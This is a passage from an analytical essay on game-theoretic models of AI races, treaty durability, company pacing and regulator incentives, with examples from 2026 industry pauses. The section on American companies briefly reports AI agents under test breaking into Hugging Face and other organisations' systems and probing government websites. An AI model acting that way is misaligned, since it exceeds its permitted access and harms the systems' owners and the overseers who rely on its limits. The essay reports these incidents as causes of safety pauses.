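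The deal that failed earlier, with δ at 0.6 and q at 0.25, can hold if every new government keeps it and voters in both countries remove any leader who cheats. Honest leaders still lose office a quarter of the time, but by our calculation the deal holds if office is worth at least 2.44 a year to each leader. If every new government instead drops the deal, removing a leader who cheated does not restore it. Voters then have no reason to remove leaders for cheating, so the deal fails however much leaders value office.

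The effect of elections on an AI agreement therefore depends on whether the opposition party accepts the goal of restraint. If the parties disagree only about who would manage a pause better, an election gives both countries a chance to recover from a breach. If one party campaigns against the pause itself, the approaching election undermines the agreement.

### Do new governments break old promises?

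Statistical evidence suggests that democracies keep their commitments better than their frequent elections might imply. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001, looking for new leaders who drew their support from different groups in society than their predecessors. Such changes were associated with a greater chance of ending an alliance early in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

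Economic commitments seem less secure. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, examined a commitment meant to help integrate capital markets, made under the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. The commitment constrained governments less after power moved from right to left, but still had a significant effect.

Mattes and Ashley Leeds later extended the research to sanctions, trade and United Nations votes, using data up to 2018. Democracies were at least as stable as other countries in every area except trade. Mattes says they are stable because leaders who need broad support tend to share many voters with their predecessors, and because legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct sudden changes. She warns that polarisation could leave too few moderate voters to pull leaders towards similar policies, and that democratic erosion could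 weaken the institutions that obstruct change.

These findings suggest that q may be well below the chance that the opposition wins. But an AI pause may resemble trade more than an alliance, because it would create obvious winners and losers at home. Many alliances also have a legislature's approval, which makes them harder to leave than executive agreements and non-binding commitments. American presidents increasingly use such agreements and commitments, according to IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*.

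The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was one of these commitments. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and President Obama did not submit the agreement to Congress as a treaty. President Trump withdrew in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Wolford's assumptions allow for this kind of reversal by a new leader with different preferences.

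According to *In the Shadow of Elections*, the withdrawal also helped conservatives and hardliners win elections in Iran, which makes future bargaining harder. One country's actions can therefore affect the chance of turnover in the other.

President Biden took office in 2021 wanting to revive the Iran nuclear deal, which Trump had left in 2018. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden could not give one, and the talks failed. Iran had other reasons to bargain hard, including the progress of its nuclear programme since 2018, but its demand was aimed at the United States rather than at any one leader. If Iran had been punishing only Trump, his departure should have made the deal easy to revive.

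A change of government has already changed domestic AI policy in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety tests to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Once he had won, anyone who took the platform seriously could have predicted the likely date. The revocation weakens Roussel and colleagues' use of the order as evidence of growing concern about losing control of AI. It does not show that Trump would have broken an agreement with China, because the order contained no commitment to another country and revoking it had no consequences for him abroad.

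### Ways out of an AI agreement

Anyone drafting an AI agreement has to decide how easily a later government can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used to train AI systems. It recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

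Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could leave the signatories bound while an outsider overtook them. Without such an outsider, he would not recommend the clause.

A change of government could also lead to withdrawal. A government with the payoffs in Gan's example would not give notice of withdrawal, because that would turn the pause into a race without giving it the advantage of surprise. A successor that cared less about catastrophe might give notice. A president who took office on 20 January and gave notice the same day would be free of Finke's agreement by 20 May.

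Requiring extraordinary events before a country can leave a treaty is unlikely to stop a determined president. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 used similar wording, and the United States left it in 2002 after President George W. Bush cited the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states. A later president could make a similar claim about Chinese AI.

A longer delay offers better protection. Countries could not give notice of leaving the Paris climate agreement in its first three years, and leaving took effect a year after notice. Together these delays lasted as long as an American presidential term. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and Biden rejoined within months. When Trump returned in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so the United States had to wait only a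 year after giving notice.

A similar delay for AI would leave the signatories exposed to the fast-moving outsider that worries Finke. The delay might also lead a successor government that opposes the agreement to break it instead of leaving it. Finke assumes that no signatory can physically stop another's AI development, so the main penalty for a violation would be a damaged reputation. He warns that countries are more likely to violate an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much.

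Any five-year agreement spans at least one American presidential election, and a different president may decide whether to renew it. Finke adds that lobbyists can time their campaigns to a fixed end date, and that developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to race. Gan's monitored pause lasts at most 18.9 months in his main example, so it could begin after an inauguration and end before the next presidential election.

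## Companies that set their own pace

A government that signs an AI agreement still has to slow down the companies that build the technology. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their companies do, so in their model this takes no effort. Their report offers some evidence for the assumption, such as American export controls and investment restrictions. But it also mentions that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks and called this necessary to win the race to AGI.

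If companies set their own pace, each country may contain several racers, and some of them may want to move faster or slower than their government does.

### More racers

Armstrong and colleagues' model allows any number of teams, so it can show what happens when five companies race instead of two countries. If no team knows any team's capability, each chooses a safety level of

μ / (n × e),

up to the maximum of 1. Here μ is the width of the range in which capabilities fall, n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Extra teams lower the safety level because a team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win in a larger field.

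The table gives the chance of disaster at full enmity, which we calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Range of capability | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Only its own capability | 10 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

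In the last row, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and extra teams make the race safer. A very capable team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning, and a larger field is more likely to include such a team. Extra teams reduce the danger only when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'.

A model with two countries would give the figures in the two-team column. If five companies were racing, it would understate the danger in the first row by 30 percentage points. Lowering μ from 1 to 0.4 would correct that figure, so the extra teams amount to a parameter shift. The source of the shift is still measurable, because companies can be counted, and a merger or a new entrant should change how much care companies take. The calculation also assumes that two American companies are as hostile to each other as to a Chinese one, which probably exaggerates the effect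 of adding companies in the same country.

In an early model, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer divides its spending between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If computing power becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both purposes. Among identical developers, this makes a disaster less likely only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. In our own example, performance is proportional to computing power, safety grows with its square root, and the odds of a good outcome are proportional to the ratio of safety to performance. Halving the computing power used for each then cuts performance by 50 percent and safety by only 29 percent, so the odds improve by 41 percent.

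Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants. But subsidising a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, so a government would have to choose carefully which developer to subsidise.

The mathematics would be the same if the developers were countries. But a model with only states leaves out the policy of taxing or subsidising domestic companies, because each state is itself the developer.

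### Companies that fear the same disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. Two companies each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, below 1. A disaster can strike at any time, but only while the leading company's capability exceeds what safety can handle, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster, each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

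The companies are pacing if they advance exactly as fast as safety does. In the simplest case, the rate at which disasters arrive, called the hazard, is the same however far the leader has gone past the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh's results then depend on two cut-offs:

- Below a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study lets both pace permanently.
- Above a hazard of (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.
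- Between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so racing is worthwhile for the pair when the hazard is lower than that. A company that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing, so it slows down only if the hazard is higher than this larger amount.

The cut-offs are 0.5 and 1 per year with the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's illustrations. We calculate that at a hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 0.40 times a company's initial annual profit and racing 0.37, so the companies are in a trust game.

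A model of two states would have made much the same predictions, since calling the players companies does not by itself change them. The three ranges of hazard resemble Roussel and colleagues' Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

The prediction changes if both companies are in the same country. Suppose this country has no foreign rival. A single decision-maker setting one speed for both companies would choose pacing at a hazard of 0.7. Two independent companies may race at that hazard, although both would be better off pacing. A single decision-maker cannot end up with this outcome at any parameter values, because it has nobody to distrust. A domestic law binding both companies would end the race without a treaty. If a foreign rival were also racing, the law would end only the domestic part of the race.

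Governments may also count harms that companies ignore. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to companies only because it ends their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies cared about any of the damage to society. In the example above, if a disaster also cost each decision-maker a year's profits, we calculate that joint pacing would beat joint racing at any hazard above 0.14 instead of 0.5. Counting more harms changes only a parameter of the model, because a single actor that cared only about its profits would behave as the companies do.

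A leading company that slowed down would also lose its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits for safety to improve. The leader does this only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise the wait would be so long that the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger.

### Progress that rivals see late

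Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know that a company has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a company's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A company that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later.

At intermediate hazards, pacing therefore holds only if the delay is short enough. We calculated the limits for the same example.

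| Hazard per year of racing | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.7 | 2.4 months |
| 0.9 | 7.3 months |
| 1.0 | Pacing holds at any delay |

These hazard rates are extreme, since 0.7 means an even chance of disaster within a year. Halving all the rates would double the permitted delays. The important result is how little extra delay can rule out pacing.

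Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. One way is to let an outside organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, follow a company's work before release as an "embedded evaluator". By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues had earlier found that teams take greater risks when they know more about one another. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to what a rival does afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can react, so each has a reason to be careful while its rival is watching. Real companies and governments can also change course during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to disclosure.

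Restraint is also harder in Gan's single-actor model when a country learns of cheating too late to respond, so this prediction is not new. But companies add a source of delay that an evaluator could measure by recording how long each one uses a system before announcing it.

### What players did in a simulated race

A game with two governments and several companies is hard to solve, but people can play it as a role-playing exercise. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which eight people played the American president and defence secretary, their Chinese counterparts, and the chief executives and heads of AI at Alphabet and Tencent. The exercise developed into *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams represent governments and companies and each turn covers about two years.

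*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When governments left companies alone, the companies raced one another. In most games, governments raced through their companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority, governments raced directly, usually after taking control of the companies.

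Companies usually sided with their own government, though Chinese companies worked more closely with theirs than American companies did. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the organisers had introduced them as separate teams. American companies more often hid their actions from their government and wanted something in return for helping it, such as favourable regulation. Even after partnering with the government, they often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced systems.

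Companies in the games urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. Some games included a pause before the most advanced systems arrived, and those games often went better. But no team delayed the final deployment of such a system because of safety concerns, although the organisers offered that choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about the dangers of AI, so ignorance does not explain the lack of delays.

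These patterns suggest that the single-actor assumption suits China better than the United States, but the game's rules helped produce them. An American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or the courts, so the finding that nationalisation is easier in China partly reflects the designers' assumptions. Most games took place in Britain or the United States, and many players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones, so their behaviour may reflect what Westerners expect of China.

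The results also call for caution because the three people who ran the games helped design them and wrote the report, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. According to Avin and colleagues, role-playing has predicted decisions in real conflicts more accurately than experts who tried to imagine the other side's position. That supports the method, but nobody can yet check this game against the outcome of a real AI race. The game is useful to modellers because it reveals moves that a two-player game leaves out, such as a company deceiving its own government about a treaty.

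### A cartel of states and companies

Some agreements need companies as members. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose one in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that ordinary arms control cannot work for AI because military and civilian systems look alike and the same system can serve both purposes. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine algorithms and training data, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's other weapons.

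Vaynman and Volpe therefore want leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Its members could require military systems to carry a technical watermark, run on separate hardware or follow special safety procedures. Rivals could then see what the others were building, and future treaties on particular weapons would be easier to verify.

Companies would join for commercial reasons, since governments might pay members more, exclude outsiders from valuable markets and help with the cost of meeting the standards. In an example of our own, complying costs a company 10, and its own government offers contracts worth 6 and help worth 3, which is not enough. Joining becomes worthwhile if a foreign government would also shut non-members out of a market worth 4 to the company.

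A model with only states cannot represent this agreement. It can show that a country complies, but not that one of its companies complies while another refuses, or that a foreign government used its market rules to persuade a company when the company's own government could not. These outcomes are new, but Vaynman and Volpe argue for the cartel in words and do not solve a game to show that it would be stable. A company might, for example, join for the benefits and then secretly sell unmarked systems to an army.

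The cartel would not slow anyone down either, because its standards concern only what military AI looks like. The chapter also assumes that companies' commercial motives will keep major advances fairly visible to everyone. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how much could go wrong with an agreement on pace if those advances were harder to see.

### American companies slow down in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, American AI companies and the US president publicly wanted different things. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's models had also broken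 into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company described a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

Calls for a slower pace also came from inside the industry. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies and global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators regardless of what others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

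Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, though he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). The next day President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, September 2026). OpenAI nevertheless shelved a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,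 WSJ reports*, September 2026).

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

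### Did the companies or the state decide?

These events are hard to reconcile with the assumption that companies follow their government's priorities. Trump wanted speed, but OpenAI stopped training its best models without any order from him. An analyst who knew only the president's preferences would have expected OpenAI to keep training them. The United States had no single policy on pace in September 2026, so no single W and C could describe the country's preferences. The companies also disagreed, since Zuckerberg saw less need for a general slowdown than Amodei did.

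A defender of the single-actor model can reply that the state still set the limits. The government passed no law on the pace of development, so each company could restart whenever it liked. The pauses followed particular accidents and look more like a carmaker's recall than a decision to leave a race. Coordination between rivals and cooperation with China, the larger parts of Amodei's plan, would probably need the government's support. Companies may also have been trying to avoid something worse. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, September 2026) cites an official's confirmation that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry.

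Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced one the day after the accord. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the country was still racing, which is what a single actor with Trump's stated views would have chosen.

We think the evidence refutes the assumption but not yet the prediction. If several companies are close to the lead, a country's progress depends on the fastest of them, so one company's pause barely slows the country. Without a law, a national pause needs every leading company to agree, so the least cautious one decides whether it happens. If that company's choice doesn't depend on the other American companies, a model can use its payoffs as the country's. If its choice does depend on them, the companies may be caught in the domestic race that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which a single-actor model cannot represent.

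Some of what the companies have said fits that account. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). A company that wants to slow down but distrusts its domestic rivals would ask for a law binding all of them. But a company that wanted to keep out smaller competitors would also welcome such a law, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned of this.

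The government can also forbid a company to go faster than a certain speed, but it has trouble making an unwilling one hurry. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct some production for national defence, yet players in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' games very rarely used it against AI companies. In the collection that includes Vaynman and Volpe's chapter, Karl Mueller expects powerful private companies to resist sacrificing efficiency to protect themselves from attack if they are not convinced of the need. Single-actor models such as Abraham and colleagues' assume that a country can always speed up, and the 2026 pauses challenge that assumption more than any other.

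A longer disagreement would be a better test. If every leading American company held back for a year while the president demanded speed, the single-actor prediction would fail. If the companies resumed within weeks, or one of them took the lead, a modeller could still predict the country's choice without including them.

### Is China closer to a single actor?

Chinese companies do seem to accept limits from their government. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off humanlike custom agents ahead of new rules on such services, according to *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, July 2026). But American companies also obey binding rules, and the Chinese rules concerned a product, not the speed of development. This case shows that Beijing can stop something it dislikes, but not that it decides how fast its companies advance.

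Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental model in August and Xiaomi released a new series in September, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). The companies may have been following the government's wish for Chinese leadership in AI or competing for customers. Either motive would lead to the same releases, so we can't tell from the releases whether the government or the companies are setting the pace.

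The American pauses were informative because the president and the companies openly disagreed. China has had no comparable public dispute over the pace of AI. Its companies rarely criticise the government in public, so their silence is weak evidence that they share its goals or would obey an order to slow down.

If China behaves as a single actor and the United States does not, each side would need different guarantees from an agreement. Washington would need to know whether Beijing was cheating, while Beijing would also need to know whether Washington could make its companies comply. Beijing might therefore want an American law before it slowed down. The White House accord would not be enough, because the companies can leave it at any time.

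## Regulators and users with incentives of their own

Beijing might want to see an American law before slowing its own AI development, but that law would slow American companies only if regulators enforced it. Regulators have their own budgets and interests, and users decide whether an AI product earns money. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators, developers and users together. Alalawi and colleagues published a journal version in 2026.

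### Strategies that spread by imitation

The model uses evolutionary game theory, which studies large groups of players who copy whoever is doing better instead of working out their own best choice. Strategies that pay well spread, and the rest die out. If x is the share of users who trust AI, it changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (payoff from trusting − payoff from not trusting).

The share of users who trust grows as long as trusting has the higher payoff. It stops changing when all users make the same choice or when both choices have the same payoff.

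This approach needs many players of each kind, though none of them has to understand the game. Some of Alalawi and colleagues' simulations have 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. The approach therefore fits a market of private auditing firms better than a country with one national regulator, because a single regulator has no peers to imitate.

### Three choices and their payoffs

Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or avoids it. The developer complies with safety rules or violates them, and the regulator enforces the rules or saves the effort of doing so.

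In the parameter set that Alalawi and colleagues use most often, a safe system is worth 4 to the user. A sale is worth 4 to the developer, who pays 0.5 to comply and a fine of 1.5 if caught violating. The regulator receives funding of 4 when the user adopts AI, for example from a tax on sales. It spends 0.5 on enforcement and another 0.5 to punish a violator. An unsafe system gives the user a fraction ε of the value of a safe one, where ε can be negative and is −0.1 in the table.

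| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Violates | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Trusts | Violates | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stays away | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stays away | Complies | Does not enforce | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
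| Stays away | Violates | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stays away | Violates | Does not enforce | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the regulator fines the developer but does not stop the sale, so the user still gets an unsafe product.

### When nobody rewards enforcement

A regulator with these payoffs always does better by not enforcing. It gains 0.5 if the developer complies and 1 if the developer commits a violation it would have to punish. Once regulators stop enforcing, developers gain 0.5 by violating. Users then abandon AI because an unsafe system harms them, and everyone ends up with 0. All three groups would be better off in the first row. Raising the fine does not help, because regulators do not impose it.

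If ε is 0.2 instead, an unsafe system is still worth 0.8 to users, so they keep using it and the country ends up with unsafe AI.

Alalawi and colleagues trace the problem to delegation. A government that hands enforcement to private auditors saves money but creates an agency problem, since the auditors have their own profits to consider. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on external auditors, and in their model an auditor does thorough work only if it gains by doing so.

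### When good regulators earn a bonus

Suppose the government pays a regulator 2 for each violator it catches, and the regulator keeps 1.5 after the cost of punishment. That is more than the 0.5 cost of enforcing, so enforcing is now profitable when developers violate the rules, but it still loses money when they comply.

This sets off a cycle. Violations make enforcement profitable, so more regulators enforce. Developers then comply, which leaves regulators with nothing to catch, so they cut back on enforcement and violations return. In some of Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, the cycle continues indefinitely while all users continue to trust AI. In others, users never come to trust AI, and enforcement and compliance disappear. In their simulations with groups of 100, users don't come to trust AI under this scheme if unsafe AI harms them.

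The averages over a cycle follow from the published equations, by our derivation for the case where all users trust:

- The share of regulators enforcing averages the cost of compliance divided by the fine, here 0.5/1.5, or one third.
- The share of developers violating averages the cost of enforcement divided by the net bonus, here also 0.5/1.5, or one third.

The second formula does not include the fine, so doubling the fine from 1.5 to 3 leaves violations at one third. It halves enforcement to one sixth, because regulators can check less often and still keep developers indifferent between complying and violating. Raising the net bonus from 1.5 to 5 cuts violations to one tenth. A government that wanted safer AI would therefore do better to pay regulators more for catching violators than to raise the fine, provided the fine already exceeds the cost of compliance.

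The paper also says that if unsafe AI harms users, a country can settle permanently into trust and compliance without enforcement. This appears to be a mistake, because under the paper's formula a developer in that situation gains 0.5 by violating, so compliance would not last.

### When users check the regulator's reputation

In the third version, users know how each regulator has behaved and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5 but loses its funding of 4, so universal trust, compliance and enforcement can now last even without a bonus.

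In the simulations with groups of 100, this solution works whether unsafe AI harms users or only serves them badly. It fails if enforcement costs 5, which is more than the regulator's funding. Regulators then give up, and discerning users avoid AI. If even an unsafe system would have benefited these users, they end up worse off than users who trust blindly.

High costs are plausible. Alalawi and colleagues point out that testing the most advanced systems takes expensive computing power and scarce experts, and that public bodies have to compete with developers for both. They recommend that governments build up their own testing capacity, as Britain did with its AI Safety Institute.

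There must also be enough discerning users. If all developers violate the rules and there is no bonus, we calculate that enforcement becomes worthwhile only when more than one user in seven checks reputations. A country with fewer such users can remain without enforcement even though enforcement takes few resources.

### Compared with a state that simply regulates

A simpler model would treat regulation as one free choice by the state. If the state regulates, developers comply whenever the fine exceeds the cost of compliance. A state that gave everyone's interests equal weight would regulate, because the payoffs in the first row of the table add up to 11 and those in the last row add up to 0.

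Adding an unrewarded regulator to this baseline has the same effect on behaviour as raising the state's enforcement costs, since a single state would also leave AI unregulated if enforcement cost it more than 11.5. However, the division between government and regulator explains why a country might get a policy that serves nobody.

The bonus scheme changes the predicted effect of a larger fine. Suppose a single state commits itself to inspecting a quarter of all developers. With a fine of 1.5, the expected penalty is 0.375, less than the 0.5 developers save by violating, so they violate. Doubling the fine raises the expected penalty to 0.75, so they comply. In the three-player model, doubling the fine leaves average violations unchanged because enforcement falls, a result that no fixed inspection rate reproduces.

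The prediction changes because the developer is a separate player who responds to the inspector. A single state that decided both whether to violate the rules and whether to inspect would never inspect, since it could only catch itself. The regulator does not have to be independent of the government for this to happen. A government that did its own inspecting, gained 2 from each violator it caught and could not commit itself in advance would go through the same cycle.

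Conditional trust mostly changes the value of a parameter, and the source of that change can be measured. The regulator enforces when its funding exceeds its costs, as a single state with the same revenue and costs would, and public accounts could supply both figures. The exception is a country that remains without enforcement because too few users are discerning. A single decision-maker would leave this trap, just as it would end a race between domestic companies that would both rather slow down.

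All these grades concern how safe AI is inside one country. None of the three versions predicts whether that country races.

### Language models in the three roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had three copies of the same language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play the three roles in the game. The players could not communicate. The payoffs came from Alalawi and colleagues, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 or 5, ε at −0.1 or 0.2, and several sizes of bonus. Games lasted either one or ten rounds.

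Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. In one-round games without it, GPT-4o usually refused to trust AI when playing the user. Adding conditional trust made GPT-4o more cooperative in all three roles. Mistral Large cooperated without conditional trust, even when the enforcement cost was high. With conditional trust, it switched to distrust, violation and no enforcement, including at the low enforcement cost where the theory predicts trust.

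Buscemi and colleagues conclude that the two models, GPT-4o and Mistral, agreed more when the game lasted ten rounds, with users showing mixed or fairly high trust without conditional trust and tending not to trust AI with it. Their detailed results fit this less well for Mistral, whose users mostly kept trusting AI even with conditional trust. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so over the rounds, while Mistral's cooperation dipped and then recovered. In a further test with conditional trust, Buscemi and colleagues gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. Under both models, the game mostly ended with users distrusting AI, developers violating the rules and regulators not enforcing them.

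Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the language models mix the payoffs with what their training data contain about public distrust of AI and its regulators. Whatever the cause, changing the language model could reverse the effect of the rule under study, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the theory. It is better evidence of how GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both from 2024, behave than of how regulators do.

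Newer language models may not be better substitutes for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models adopt extreme policies in races between companies, while human players vary more. In these races, unsafe development earns a higher payoff in every round, and the company that makes the most progress wins a prize of 100.

### Users who check for themselves

Conditional trust assumes that users know which regulators do their job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) examines where that knowledge comes from and adds a fourth group, the journalists and other commentators who recommend AI systems or warn against them. A commentator can either guess or pay to investigate.

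If commentators investigate developers and users follow their advice, an unsafe product finds no buyers. With the values above, complying then earns a developer 3.5 and violating earns nothing, even if no regulator enforces anything. The press can therefore replace the regulator, provided that investigating pays. From the published payoffs, it pays when it costs less than

(chance that a guess is wrong) × (reputation gained by being right + reputation lost by being wrong).

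If a commentator gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong, and guesses are wrong half the time, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1. For a newspaper, working out whether a frontier AI system is safe could cost far more than the credit it would earn is worth.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) let users do the checking. They argue that earlier models confuse trusting a product with adopting it, and define trust as checking less often. A user and a developer meet for ten rounds. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some check every round and stop adopting if they find a violation. Two other types start by checking every round but switch to occasional checks, one after three safe rounds in a row and the other after three unsafe ones. The regulator appears only as a penalty for unsafe development and is no longer a player.

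The populations can settle permanently in three ways:

- Users stay away and developers are unsafe, which can last if unsafe AI harms users.
- Everyone uses unsafe AI, which can last if unsafe AI still benefits users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone uses safe AI, which can last if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

The more sophisticated kinds of trust add no outcomes to this list, but they affect which one a population reaches. In one simulation, safety reduces a developer's payoff by 0.5 and the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1, so the penalty alone cannot make developers safe. They still become safe if checking reduces users' payoffs only slightly. A developer whom a user catches in the first round sells nothing afterwards and averages 0.39 a round, while a safe developer earns 3.5. If a check reduces a user's payoff by 0.5, safety rises and falls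 in cycles, because users who see only safe products stop checking them. If it reduces the payoff by 1, users eventually stop using AI.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated players who learn from their own experience instead of copying others. These players occasionally try something at random, which keeps some users checking. When players experimented one time in ten, 56 percent of developers stayed safe even at a checking cost of 2, but almost all became unsafe at that cost when players experimented one time in a hundred.

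In both extensions, someone other than the state pressures companies to make AI safe. That weakens the assumption that a country without effective regulators must have unsafe AI. But users can only punish companies for harm that they notice and that affects them. They would have little chance to stop buying after a loss of control over superintelligence, or to detect dangerous work on an unreleased system.

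### What a rival state would add

None of these models contains a second country. Alalawi and colleagues call it essential to model competition between "regulatory blocs", in which developers move to countries with friendlier rules and regulators copy more successful regulators abroad. Bashir and colleagues also leave competing jurisdictions to future work.

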